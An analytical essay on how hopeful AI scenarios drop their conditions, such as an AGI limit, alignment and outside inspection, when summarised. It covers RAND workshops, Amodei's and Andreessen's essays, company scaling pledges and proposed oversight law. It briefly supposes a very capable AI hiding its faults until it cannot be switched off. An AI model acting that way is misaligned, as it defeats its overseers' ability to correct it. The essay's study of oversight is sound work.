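Rising Choir began as an entry in a worldbuilding challenge about 2045 and took second place, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. The entrants were early-career professionals working on AI, and Robert Lempert of RAND had taught them the method. RAND staff then edited the scenario with help from ChatGPT.

In this future, an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and proposes compromises on anything from a drinking fountain to a treaty. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and they do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks. Solar power and batteries are 90 per cent cheaper. Everyone has a right to a basic amount of computing power and a basic income. The world economy is twenty times larger.

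RAND staff wrote The Singularis as a less decentralised counterpart. In it, people whose bodies and minds are enhanced with AI live in harmony with people who are not enhanced. AI systems allocate resources and assign tasks, and people work ten hours a week. The description also mentions some problems, including "the risks of existential AI hazards" and a possible split between enhanced and unenhanced people.

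The organisers supplied both futures because the participants had no shared idea of a good future with AI and no time to write one.

### The limit on AGI

In the full text of Rising Choir, "AI has not evolved into AGI, constrained by both regulatory and developmental limits." Much of the scenario's safety depends on this stipulation, because billions of robots are easier to keep under human direction if no AI system can reason across as many fields as people do.

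The sentence gives two causes that would require very different paths. If AGI proved too hard to build, the world was lucky and nobody needed to forbid it. If companies could have built it but regulators stopped them, someone must have kept up a worldwide ban for years, with inspectors, penalties and the agreement of rival states. A group working backward would have to decide how much each cause contributed, because planners can work toward a ban but can only hope that AGI is too hard to build.

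Other parts of the scenario would make a ban harder to enforce. Computing power is a universal right, energy is abundant, and authority is spread so widely that it is hard to see who would stop a secret project. To become twenty times larger in twenty years, the world economy would also have to grow by about 16 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent years. A company in such a boom could expect to make a fortune by going one step further and building AGI. The scenario explains that regulators don't let the robots receive software updates over the air because of past security problems, but it gives no such history for the limit on AGI.

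The participants were unlikely to ask about it, because the organisers had told them beforehand that the workshop would not focus on the nearest subject, existential risks from AGI. It would focus on helping to ensure that powerful, widespread AI leads to a broadly desirable future. There are reasons for this choice, since the day was short, plenty of other meetings are about catastrophe, and a group that begins with human extinction may never get to wages and schools. But in a backcast, avoiding a catastrophe is one of the conditions for the good future, so setting it aside leaves the path incomplete. The instruction fits The Singularis particularly badly, because existential hazards are among that future's unsolved problems and its residents must somehow have survived them.

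Within a year of the workshop, the limit had also disappeared from shorter versions of Rising Choir. Lempert and colleagues summarise the scenario in three paragraphs and mention the tightly regulated robots, but the sentence about AGI appears only in their appendix. The Foresight Institute's public summary also omits the limit. Readers of either summary would learn about the robots, the cheap energy and the new kind of democracy, but not that this world had managed without AGI.

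### What the groups discussed instead

In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly questioned whether V.O.I.C.E. could exist. Participants compared it with TikTok, which also shapes opinion but belongs to a single company. They doubted that a radically decentralised project would give enough weight to expert knowledge, and they expected national differences over data and free speech to hinder one global platform.

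They also doubted the twentyfold growth, because new technology has not always made economies more productive and workers would need retraining. Populations are also likely to shrink in China, Western Europe and South Korea, so robots would have to make up for the missing workers before they could add to growth. These are good objections, and a group could turn several of them into conditions for reaching that future. But this group spent much of its hour discussing whether the future was believable, which left less time to work out what it would require.

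The Singularis group made more progress on a path to its scenario. Patients with chronic diseases begin to demand AI enhancements as treatment, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually go beyond curing disease. Each step has someone with a reason to take it. Working through the steps also raised questions that were missing from the scenario. Participants noted that 60 per cent of Americans have some chronic condition, and asked who would decide which of them got enhanced. They also asked what to do about enhancements that make people better criminals. The same approach would have worked for the AI systems that run the economy in The Singularis, since somebody must have decided that they were fit to run it.

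After lunch, the Rising Choir group broadened its discussion to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's examples of people coordinating complicated matters without a state in charge. It also sketched the start of a path in which a political or economic shock provokes a backlash and people use technology to organise themselves in a decentralised way. Participants realised that such a shock could just as easily lead to a bad outcome.

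The group came closest to addressing the AGI limit when it argued that AI would be less transformational than some people expect and would "certainly not be a technological singularity", the point at which AI escapes human control and improves itself until it surpasses all human intelligence. If that forecast is right, nobody needs to limit AGI. But the group didn't say why it was so sure, and Hassabis and Patel now expect AI to match human experts within a few years. A path to Rising Choir that starts in late 2026 needs an explanation of the limit even more than one that started in 2024. Lempert and colleagues report no discussion of who imposed the limit, how anyone enforced it or what would have happened if it had failed.

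Existential risk did come up in the other group's afternoon session, as part of a story about lobbying. Participants recalled that many scientists had signed open letters about the danger in the early 2020s, and that large companies had then proposed licensing schemes that looked like attempts to capture their regulators. The story is a serious warning for anyone who puts "enforceable rules on developers" on a condition tree, because established companies may write the rules to keep out competitors, but it has no bearing on whether the scientists were right.

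### Governance without alignment

The participants said much more about other kinds of governance. Many expected a few companies to control AI services on which the whole economy depended. Some thought governments might end up regulating these services as utilities, like electricity, to keep them affordable, reliable and open to everyone. Participants also favoured agreements among many countries, so that companies would not face conflicting regulations, though they recognised that governments currently prefer bilateral ones.

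The participants' most useful point was that governments get much of their technical advice from employees of the firms they are supposed to regulate. Private spending on research has outgrown public spending in the United States, and many leading researchers have left universities for companies. An agency needs staff who understand AI systems to break up an AI monopoly, judge a developer's safety tests or enforce a limit on AGI. The participants therefore identified a precondition for the AGI limit, although they didn't discuss the limit itself.

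By the end of the day, none of these conditions had a date or anyone responsible for meeting it. The Singularis group's call for a more dynamic, informed and flexible regulatory system was general enough that almost any company or campaigner would say they wanted the same.

The published discussions do not cover alignment. Lempert and colleagues write that public oversight could help ensure that AI development "aligns with societal goals", but they mean that private interests should not dominate it. A publicly owned laboratory could meet that condition and still build a system whose behaviour its engineers could not verify. Alignment probably did not come up because people mostly hear about it in discussions of existential risk, which the organisers had set aside. Governance came up anyway, probably because former members of Congress know about monopolies and understaffed agencies from their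 work.

Working backward also may not have produced the governance conditions. The historical cases covered workers displaced by machines, booms and crashes in new technologies, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. They came with questions about how to regulate AI monopolies and fund research, and the afternoon's conclusions read much like answers to those questions. The Rising Choir group had brought up monopolies in the morning, but its members had already received the cases to read.

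None of the cases was about governments holding back a dangerous technology. A case on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or on laws against human cloning might have prompted someone to ask how the world of Rising Choir held back AGI.

The history could also have helped with lead times. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911. If governments had begun to tackle AI monopolies at the time of the workshop and moved at the same speed, they would have finished in 2045. Progress was also slow in the case on displaced workers. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, real wages took about 70 years to begin to keep up with productivity, though some economic historians think that wages recovered sooner. A backcaster who wants AI's gains to reach ordinary workers by 2045 therefore has to explain what made the gains spread so much faster than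 they did then.

### Four lessons and no evaluation

Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, because the groups criticised the scenarios in the morning and took a wider view in the afternoon. They acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the workshops. A second hour on the same future might have widened the discussion even without the history, and the advance reading kept the morning sessions from being a fully valid comparison. Most participants also had earlier ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute, so they may have been unusually receptive.

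The proceedings are the organisers' summary, not a transcript. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that useful AI can be built cheaply, but that example became famous only in January 2025, seven months after the workshop.

The organisers drew four lessons for future workshops:

- Participants should write their own scenarios, even if this takes a second day.
- The scenarios should be more detailed and draw on data, for example about jobs, wealth and the balance of power between countries.
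- A wider range of people should take part, including ordinary citizens and people from marginalised communities.
- Organisers should test whether history helps, using surveys before and after, and by running some workshops without it.

These are sensible, and organisers could easily apply the last one to the question of scope too, by telling only half the groups that existential risk was off the agenda.

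RAND has since run exercises that include the loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption from advanced AI. Players considered what people would need when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. The games are not backcasts, because they start from a crisis instead of a desired future. But a backcaster could check a path to a desired future against the players' list of needs to see what it leaves out.

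### Working backward from futures nobody chose

On 29 and 30 July 2026, two years after the RAND workshop, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust held a meeting in Washington to plan for AI's effects on work. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes the meeting. About a third of the 46 participants came from industry, including leading AI developers, and most of the others came from unions and civil society groups.

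They worked with two versions of 2030. In the "Slow" future, AI improves steadily, and people get fewer hours of work than they want or their earnings fluctuate. In the "Fast" future, jobs disappear faster than new ones are created. The participants worked backward from both to find actions worth starting in 2026 whichever future arrived.

The exercise was a backcast only in a loose sense, because nobody had chosen either future as desirable. By the usual definitions, both are exploratory scenarios. The goal of broadly shared prosperity came from the organisers' existing work. People who work backward from mass unemployment will mostly find ways to cope with it, such as better unemployment insurance, and may not ask what would have prevented it. The organisers had argued in an earlier Partnership on AI post, *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, that a concrete future gives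 people something to deliberate on besides probabilities, but the participants still disagreed about the probabilities.

The Fast future did make participants think about lead times. In the discussions about the United States, they suggested expanding Medicare and Social Security because there might be no time to set up new programmes. This is more specific than any condition the RAND groups agreed on. Some also wanted triggers that would expand support automatically when conditions worsened, an idea similar to the World Convention's milestones. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

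Many participants left worried that their proposals might be too small for the Fast future or, in condition-tree terms, that their set of conditions was not sufficient. Partnership on AI treated this worry as a finding and planned two more reports, one to develop the scenarios and the other to refine the recommendations.

One proposal for human control was to pause AI agents already in use so that people could review their effects. It met more resistance than any other idea in the global discussions. Opponents argued that it makes more sense to address risks before deployment, through design and regulation, than to withdraw systems afterwards. Prevention usually takes less effort, but some faults appear only in use, and businesses already rely on many agents that were released without such regulation. The authority to stop a running system is one of the conditions that survived the deletion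 test in the cancer example, yet a well-informed group resisted a version of it here. Because of the meeting's confidentiality rule, outsiders can't tell whether the objections came from AI companies, unions or someone else.

### Participants who wrote their own futures

Academic researchers have also let participants describe the future they want, as the RAND organisers recommended. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about AI systems whose parts, such as code, training data or the trained model, are available for others to study and reuse. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them academics. Groups of seven to nine imagined the world they wanted in ten years, then listed actions that would lead to it and questions for researchers.

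The groups broadly agreed on the future they wanted, a world of shared prosperity in which AI is a common resource, but agreed much less on how to reach it. One group's list included both compulsory openness and closing systems when necessary to protect marginalised communities. Elsewhere, one proposal would shield developers of open systems from legal trouble, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. A vision statement alone would have concealed these conflicts, which is a good argument for having participants plan the actions too.

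Several disputes were about whether openness is sufficient. Some participants expected it to spread power by itself, while others thought its value depended on who builds, governs and uses the systems. The groups could have made progress by supposing that every model was open but only three companies could afford the computers to run the best ones. If shared prosperity doesn't follow in that case, the list needs a condition about access to computers, and the workshop did propose public computing facilities. The organisers avoided seeking consensus because it can silence minorities. This kept the contradictory views visible, but a legislature would still have to choose between them.

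One of the workshop's eight areas of action covered safety, responsibility and usefulness. Participants asked for safeguards against misuse, but Smith and colleagues report no proposal for checking whether a system pursues what its users intend. Participants also wanted ways to withdraw models, which is particularly difficult with open models because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop on the semiconductor industry, which makes the chips that AI runs on. It took place in Europe in early 2025 with 18 experts from industry, universities and policy. On the first day, they mapped the industry's problems, rated them by likelihood and severity, and recommended remedies. On the second day, they described ideal futures for 2030 and beyond, and assigned measures to governments, companies,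 academics and others. Thirteen people took part in the activities on the first day and eleven on the second, so only about six can have done both.

Assigning measures to particular kinds of organisation is an improvement on the RAND workshop, though a measure assigned to "governments" still lacks a named ministry and a deadline. The most concrete proposal was a coloured label, graded A to E, that would show buyers how much pollution went into making a device. The participants also noticed that two popular goals conflict. If every region builds its own chip factories to avoid depending on others, the industry will use more water and energy and release more long-lasting chemicals.

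The workshop was about chip factories, so it reasonably left out alignment, but its ideal future would affect the control of AI. The participants wanted governments to ensure "(unlimited) access to technology" and objected that export controls shut out smaller and poorer countries. A government trying to enforce Rising Choir's limit on AGI would probably want to track the most advanced chips and refuse to sell them to some buyers. A condition for one good future can therefore obstruct another, and planners will find such conflicts only by comparing the futures.

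The four workshops differed as follows in who set the end state and what the participants could be expected to find:

| Workshop | Who set the end state | Main conditions that participants derived | What was out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and Long Run Institute, 2024 | Existential Hope entrants and RAND staff | Expertise in government, limits on monopolies, international rules | Existential risk from AGI, by the organisers' decision |
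| "Slow" and "Fast" futures, 2026 | The organisers, who presented neither future as a goal | Taxes on AI wealth, stronger bargaining rights, public services that don't depend on having a job | No stated exclusion, but the subject was work and the economy |
| Openness in AI | The participants | Public computing facilities, shared standards, community governance, safeguards against misuse | No stated exclusion, but the subject was openness |
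| Semiconductors, 2025 | The participants | Emissions labels, cooperation between regions, wider access to knowledge | No stated exclusion, but the subject was the chip industry |

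## Keeping the conditions attached when the vision is published

Suppose the cancer group publishes its whole condition tree, with a date and an owner for every entry. A press officer cuts the forty pages to one and opens with "AI could halve cancer deaths by 2040", which fairly describes what the group wants. A newspaper prints that sentence, and a minister repeats it in a speech. By then the conditions about inspectors, the treaty and rural clinics are missing, although nobody decided to remove them.

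### How a condition gets lost

Summaries keep the end state because people can picture it and describe it briefly. The path involves details such as a bill that takes three years to pass, an agency that can't find staff and a dispute over who pays for the clinics. Anyone short of space will cut the path first, since the end state still makes sense without it. That is probably why both short versions of Rising Choir leave out the limit on AGI.

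If each person who retells the cancer future has an 80% chance of keeping any given condition, that condition has a 51% chance of surviving three retellings, and four independent conditions have a 7% chance of all surviving. The halved death rate will almost certainly survive, because it is what the story is about.

Authors have some influence over what others repeat. In 2014 Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University and his colleagues compared 462 British press releases about health research with the news stories that followed. When a press release gave readers stronger advice than the research did, 58 per cent of the stories did so too, compared with 17 per cent when the press release was accurate. The comparison can't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration, but a condition left out of the press release probably has little chance of reaching the newspaper.

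Other people leave conditions out on purpose, since they can want the benefits without accepting the reasoning behind them. For example, a company that sells diagnostic software can quote the halved death rate and omit the inspectors, and the group can't stop it.

### Presents and treehouses

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child who expects presents. He compares conditional optimism to the feeling of a child who is planning a treehouse and knows it will take wood, nails and help from friends. Both children may be equally cheerful, so asking only how they feel about next week wouldn't show which kind of optimism each has.

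Romer was writing about natural resource prices, which have not risen over the long run in two centuries even though people now extract hundreds of times as much each year. He argues that people produced this progress in response to incentives, and that bad incentives produce harmful progress too, such as cheaper ways to extract fossil fuel. He then puts an "essential condition" directly beside an "optimistic conclusion". The condition is that governments adopt policies that start modestly and grow, such as a tax on greenhouse gases that begins very low and rises on a known schedule. The conclusion is that people can end extreme poverty and stop doing new harm to the environment.

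This is a good model for anyone writing a hopeful scenario, but it assumes international agreement. Romer bets that other nations will follow fairly easily once the United States takes the lead. Stating a condition clearly was also not enough to get it met, since the United States still has no national carbon tax.

### *Machines of Loving Grace*

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described what the world might look like five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. In his vision, medicine makes 50 to 100 years of progress in that time and eliminates most cancer. In a "dream scenario", poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year.

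Amodei is careful about many of the conditions. He discusses at length what would hold back even a very intelligent system, including slow experiments, missing data and the legal requirements for clinical trials. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within the period, but only with a huge effort. He is most guarded about politics, where he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

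Amodei says much less about alignment. He says at the outset that he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and that the risks are the only thing standing between people and a fundamentally positive future. After that, alignment comes up mainly in a parenthesis, which says that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He openly assumes alignment but doesn't explain how anyone achieved it. He wrote the essay this way because Anthropic already published a good deal about risks, and he thought a concrete vision would advance discussion more than a heavily hedged one. He later wrote a separate essay on the dangers, which the blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describes as the follow-up, but readers can easily share one essay without the other.

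Summaries of Amodei's hopeful essay differ in how much of its conditions they keep. Ralph Losey, a lawyer, opens *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* with a century of medical progress in a decade, cures for depression and an end to much poverty, qualified only by the word "might". The summary of Amodei (2024) in an online bibliography keeps one condition, that distributing the benefits fairly takes deliberate effort. *Dario Amodei’s 《Machines of Loving Grace》*, by a blogger called madplay, does better than both. Its statement of the core claim begins by supposing that people develop powerful AI well and keep it relatively well controlled, so anyone who quotes the whole sentence also quotes the condition.

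More surprisingly, Amodei left out his own conditions when he restated his vision briefly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom". In 2024, he had counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, and he had doubted that democracy's triumph was even likely. He may believe that period has already begun, and he turns to the serious risks in the next paragraph. Still, a journalist who quoted only that sentence would quote him accurately but omit both qualifications. Four retellings are too few to show how common such omissions are.

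### *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*

The American technology investor Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also attaches a condition to the benefits of AI, which he says can save lives "if we let it". He worries that somebody will slow it down. If a delay prevents an AI that would have saved people, he counts their deaths as a form of murder. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) highlighted that claim the next day.

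Andreessen mentions safety mainly as something to oppose. Under the heading "The Enemy", he lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization. His history also leaves out conditions. He writes that people faced starvation and invented the Green Revolution, and faced pandemics and invented vaccines. But governments also had to pay for irrigation and fertilizer, and smallpox disappeared only after health workers tracked down cases village by village.

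Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints" whose work, he says, will turn the reader into a techno-optimist. The list includes Paul Romer, but Romer's *Conditional Optimism* says that progress is not free and that bad policy can encourage harmful inventions. Andreessen may admire Romer for other work, but Romer's plainly stated condition made no difference to how Andreessen used his name.

### Ways to attach a condition, from wording to law

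The easiest way to keep a condition attached to a benefit is to state both in the same sentence, as in "AI could halve cancer deaths by 2040 if inspectors from outside the companies can test the systems and stop them." People who quote this are less likely to drop the condition by accident. Such a sentence is duller and has room for only one or two conditions, so writers should usually choose those that people are least likely to meet. Each condition must also be specific, since "if everything goes right" gives readers nothing to check.

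Adding an owner and a date to a condition gives readers someone to ask about it. For example, a journalist can call the ministry to follow up on "if the health ministry gets its inspection bill through parliament by June 2029". The authors lose some goodwill by doing this, because a ministry that is happy to appear in an internal plan may refuse to appear in a public one. They then have to print "no owner", which rightly makes the future they describe look less likely.

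Public indicators let people keep track of a condition after news coverage ends. The cancer group could report each year how many leading AI developers give outside evaluators employee-like access. Climate modellers could have done the same with the rate of carbon removal, and Foresight's Metaculus questions partly do this for AI Pathways. But somebody has to pay for the tracking until 2040, and companies may learn to improve only the number, for example by admitting an evaluator but giving her nothing important to examine. Alignment is particularly hard to track because nobody has a good way to measure it.

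In an if-then commitment, someone promises what they will do if a specified thing happens. The July 2026 proposals for automatic increases in welfare support were of this kind. An AI company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. The company may lose money by keeping the promise while rivals carry on, and it can change the promise later.

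Law is stronger because a company can't amend a statute by itself. But it is slow to pass and correct, requires inspectors and courts, and gives a government powers that somebody else has to watch.

### Companies' promises to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Three months later, OpenAI said it would stop developing any model whose risk it still rated "critical" after adding safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

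Some of these promises worked. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would seriously help someone make a weapon, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards its policy required. OpenAI made a similar decision about an agent two months later. In both cases, the company could keep its promise and still launch its product.

Companies kept less strictly to conditions that might have stopped them. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Since October 2024 it had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025 but promised to announce any use of it publicly. In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the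 commitment to stop even if its rivals did not, a change Nathan Calvin complained about. Anthropic now promised to delay development if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

All of this can happen in good faith, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. A thorough backcaster in 2023 would have listed "rivals make the same promise" as a condition for "Anthropic pauses when it should", and would have seen that nobody was responsible for meeting that condition. Publishing the policies did let outsiders compare the versions and see which conditions had changed.

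Both companies have since slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the legislation Amodei wants. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its releases. These pauses are decent evidence that the companies will sometimes give up an advantage for safety, but they were voluntary, so each company can decide whether to pause again.

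On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made another promise of this type in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again in a parenthesis. He believes AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He gives no threshold for stopping, and no outsider would judge whether Anthropic had reached one. VandeHei and Allen mention reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already think their companies' most powerful internal models can't be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. It is hard to tell how many more people, or how senior, would have to agree before "we" believed differently.

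### Amodei's proposals for law

Most of that essay is about turning such promises into law. As Parekh and VandeHei and Allen describe them, Amodei's five principles would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model (the most capable kind) from the start of training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine these models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
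3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access, much as bank examiners do.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
5. A qualified agency holds back models that reach set levels of capability without safeguards to match.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks companies should remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

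These principles would meet several of the cancer group's conditions for control. An agency that can block a training run gives an outsider the power to compel a developer, and evaluators inside the company could supply some of the evidence that correction will work. But to hold back models with inadequate safeguards, the agency has to be able to tell which safeguards are inadequate, and METR's reviews suggest that this is still hard for outsiders. The plan also makes the government stronger. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions by officials, which would help, but the cancer group also wanted courts, legislatures and security forces that could refuse a government's orders.

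Anthropic has begun to observe the waiting period voluntarily, but for only 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The gap suggests roughly how much of this condition a company will meet while its rivals are free to ignore it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, but they did not propose that a government enforce those limits.

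Amodei had first called for a slowdown on 12 September. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws by early December. Eleven weeks is very little time for a legislature to pass a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that a bill could advance once Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House may resist it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

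Amodei acknowledges the delay in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. If inspection takes the six years that the cancer group allowed, a bill introduced in 2027 would lead to the first full round of inspections by 2033, but Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

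### Who benefits from the conditions

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it. VandeHei and Allen quote him as reasoning that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which big labs can afford, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that run many small custom models can't. People outside the political right share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

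Sacks is right that fixed costs are a heavier burden on small companies. A $10 million audit would take a thousandth of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, and half the revenue of one with sales of $20 million. But Amodei's proposals are for the most capable models, which very few companies can afford to train, so most small businesses would be exempt. The drawback is that some safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

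A condition can suit an established company and still be necessary. The deletion test works the same way whoever proposed the condition. It also helps to check whether people with no models to sell want something similar. In August, before Amodei's first essay, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which makes tentative proposals for slowing American AI development.

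Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval and has told the labs to slow down by themselves if they are worried. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he adds that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". The recent pauses suggest that labs can slow down without a law. Another advantage of liability is that nobody needs to know the right safeguard beforehand. However, courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei's combination of regulation and liability therefore seems better than either alone.

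### Wrong conditions, long lists and learning by building

People may also settle on a condition too early and get it wrong, as Lovins did with coal. The remedy is to commit to what the condition should achieve and leave the method open to revision. Amodei did something like this in the autumn of 2026. In a September essay, he suggested two ways to slow AI development: limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, and blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. In a November essay, he preferred the block because it rewards companies for making models safer. Anyone can compare the two essays and dispute the change. A revision does more damage when authors make it silently, or when only the people the condition restrains can approve it.

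A long list of conditions may discourage readers. Romer's hunch is that pessimism breeds denial and apathy, while conditional optimism brings out the best in people. Oettingen's experiments are better evidence that people need to see obstacles, though each of her subjects faced only one main obstacle. A sensible compromise is to put the two or three least likely conditions in the summary, say how many others there are, and publish the full tree with it.

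Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, can object that people learn to make things safe by building them. On this view, conditions written beforehand are mostly guesses, and people die because of the delay. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, and he has a point, because coal smoke killed a great many people in the meantime. Aviation supports his side even better, since engineers made airliners safe largely by studying crashes.

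But engineers could learn from crashes because investigators had the right to examine the wreckage, airlines everywhere heard the results, and no single crash could kill all of the industry's passengers. Learning by building therefore requires that someone find the faults and tell others about them, and that people still be able to correct the first bad failure. Amodei's proposal that developers disclose serious incidents would help with the reporting. An accelerationist who accepts these conditions can still argue for building quickly, but has to explain how people would recover if a very capable system hid its faults until it was too late to switch it off.

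### An experiment on retelling

Advocates of backcasting can reasonably hope that readers will remember a condition better if they have seen why the future depends on it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the test would be cheap. Researchers could randomly give readers one of three texts about halving cancer deaths by 2040:

- a plain vision, which describes the hospitals and the patients;
- the same vision followed by a list of the ten conditions;
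- a full backcast, which works back through the same ten conditions and explains who met each one, when, and what would have failed without it.

The researchers should add details of hospital life to the shorter texts to make them all equally long, so that length doesn't explain the result. A week later, they would ask the readers, without warning, to summarise the text from memory in about 100 words for a friend who hasn't seen it. Two people who don't know which text each reader had would then classify what happened to each condition in the summaries.

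| What the summary contains | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The condition, stated as something the future depends on | "It only works if outside inspectors can shut the systems down" | Kept |
| A vaguer version | "It only works if the AI is safe" | Weakened |
| The condition as an established fact | "Safe AI systems halve cancer deaths" | Stipulated |
| An easier or more speculative replacement | "It only works if the AI systems check one another" | Substituted |
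| Nothing | "AI halves cancer deaths" | Dropped |

The main result would be the share of readers whose summaries include at least one condition on control or the abuse of power. The researchers should also count how many benefits each reader remembers, because people who forget most of a difficult text will forget its conditions too. Readers of the plain vision won't have seen any conditions, so their summaries would show how many people add one unprompted.

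If 20 per cent of the list's readers and 30 per cent of the backcast's readers keep such a condition, the researchers need about 290 summaries from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To allow for a quarter of the readers dropping out during the week, they should recruit about 400 for each text, or 1,200 in all. A fourth group could test the simplest remedy by reading a vision that states one condition in the same sentence as the main benefit.

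The researchers could then give each summary to someone without access to the original and ask how likely the future is and what people would have to do first. This would measure the effect of a second retelling. It would also be worth repeating the experiment with people who shorten texts for a living, such as journalists and ministers' speechwriters, since paid volunteers are unlike them.

If the backcast does clearly better than the list, organisers have a good reason to publish the path as well as the conditions. If the two do equally well, a list is enough for the public. If hardly anyone retains any conditions from either text, authors who care about alignment should spend less time on the wording of their scenarios and more on getting indicators, commitments and laws adopted.
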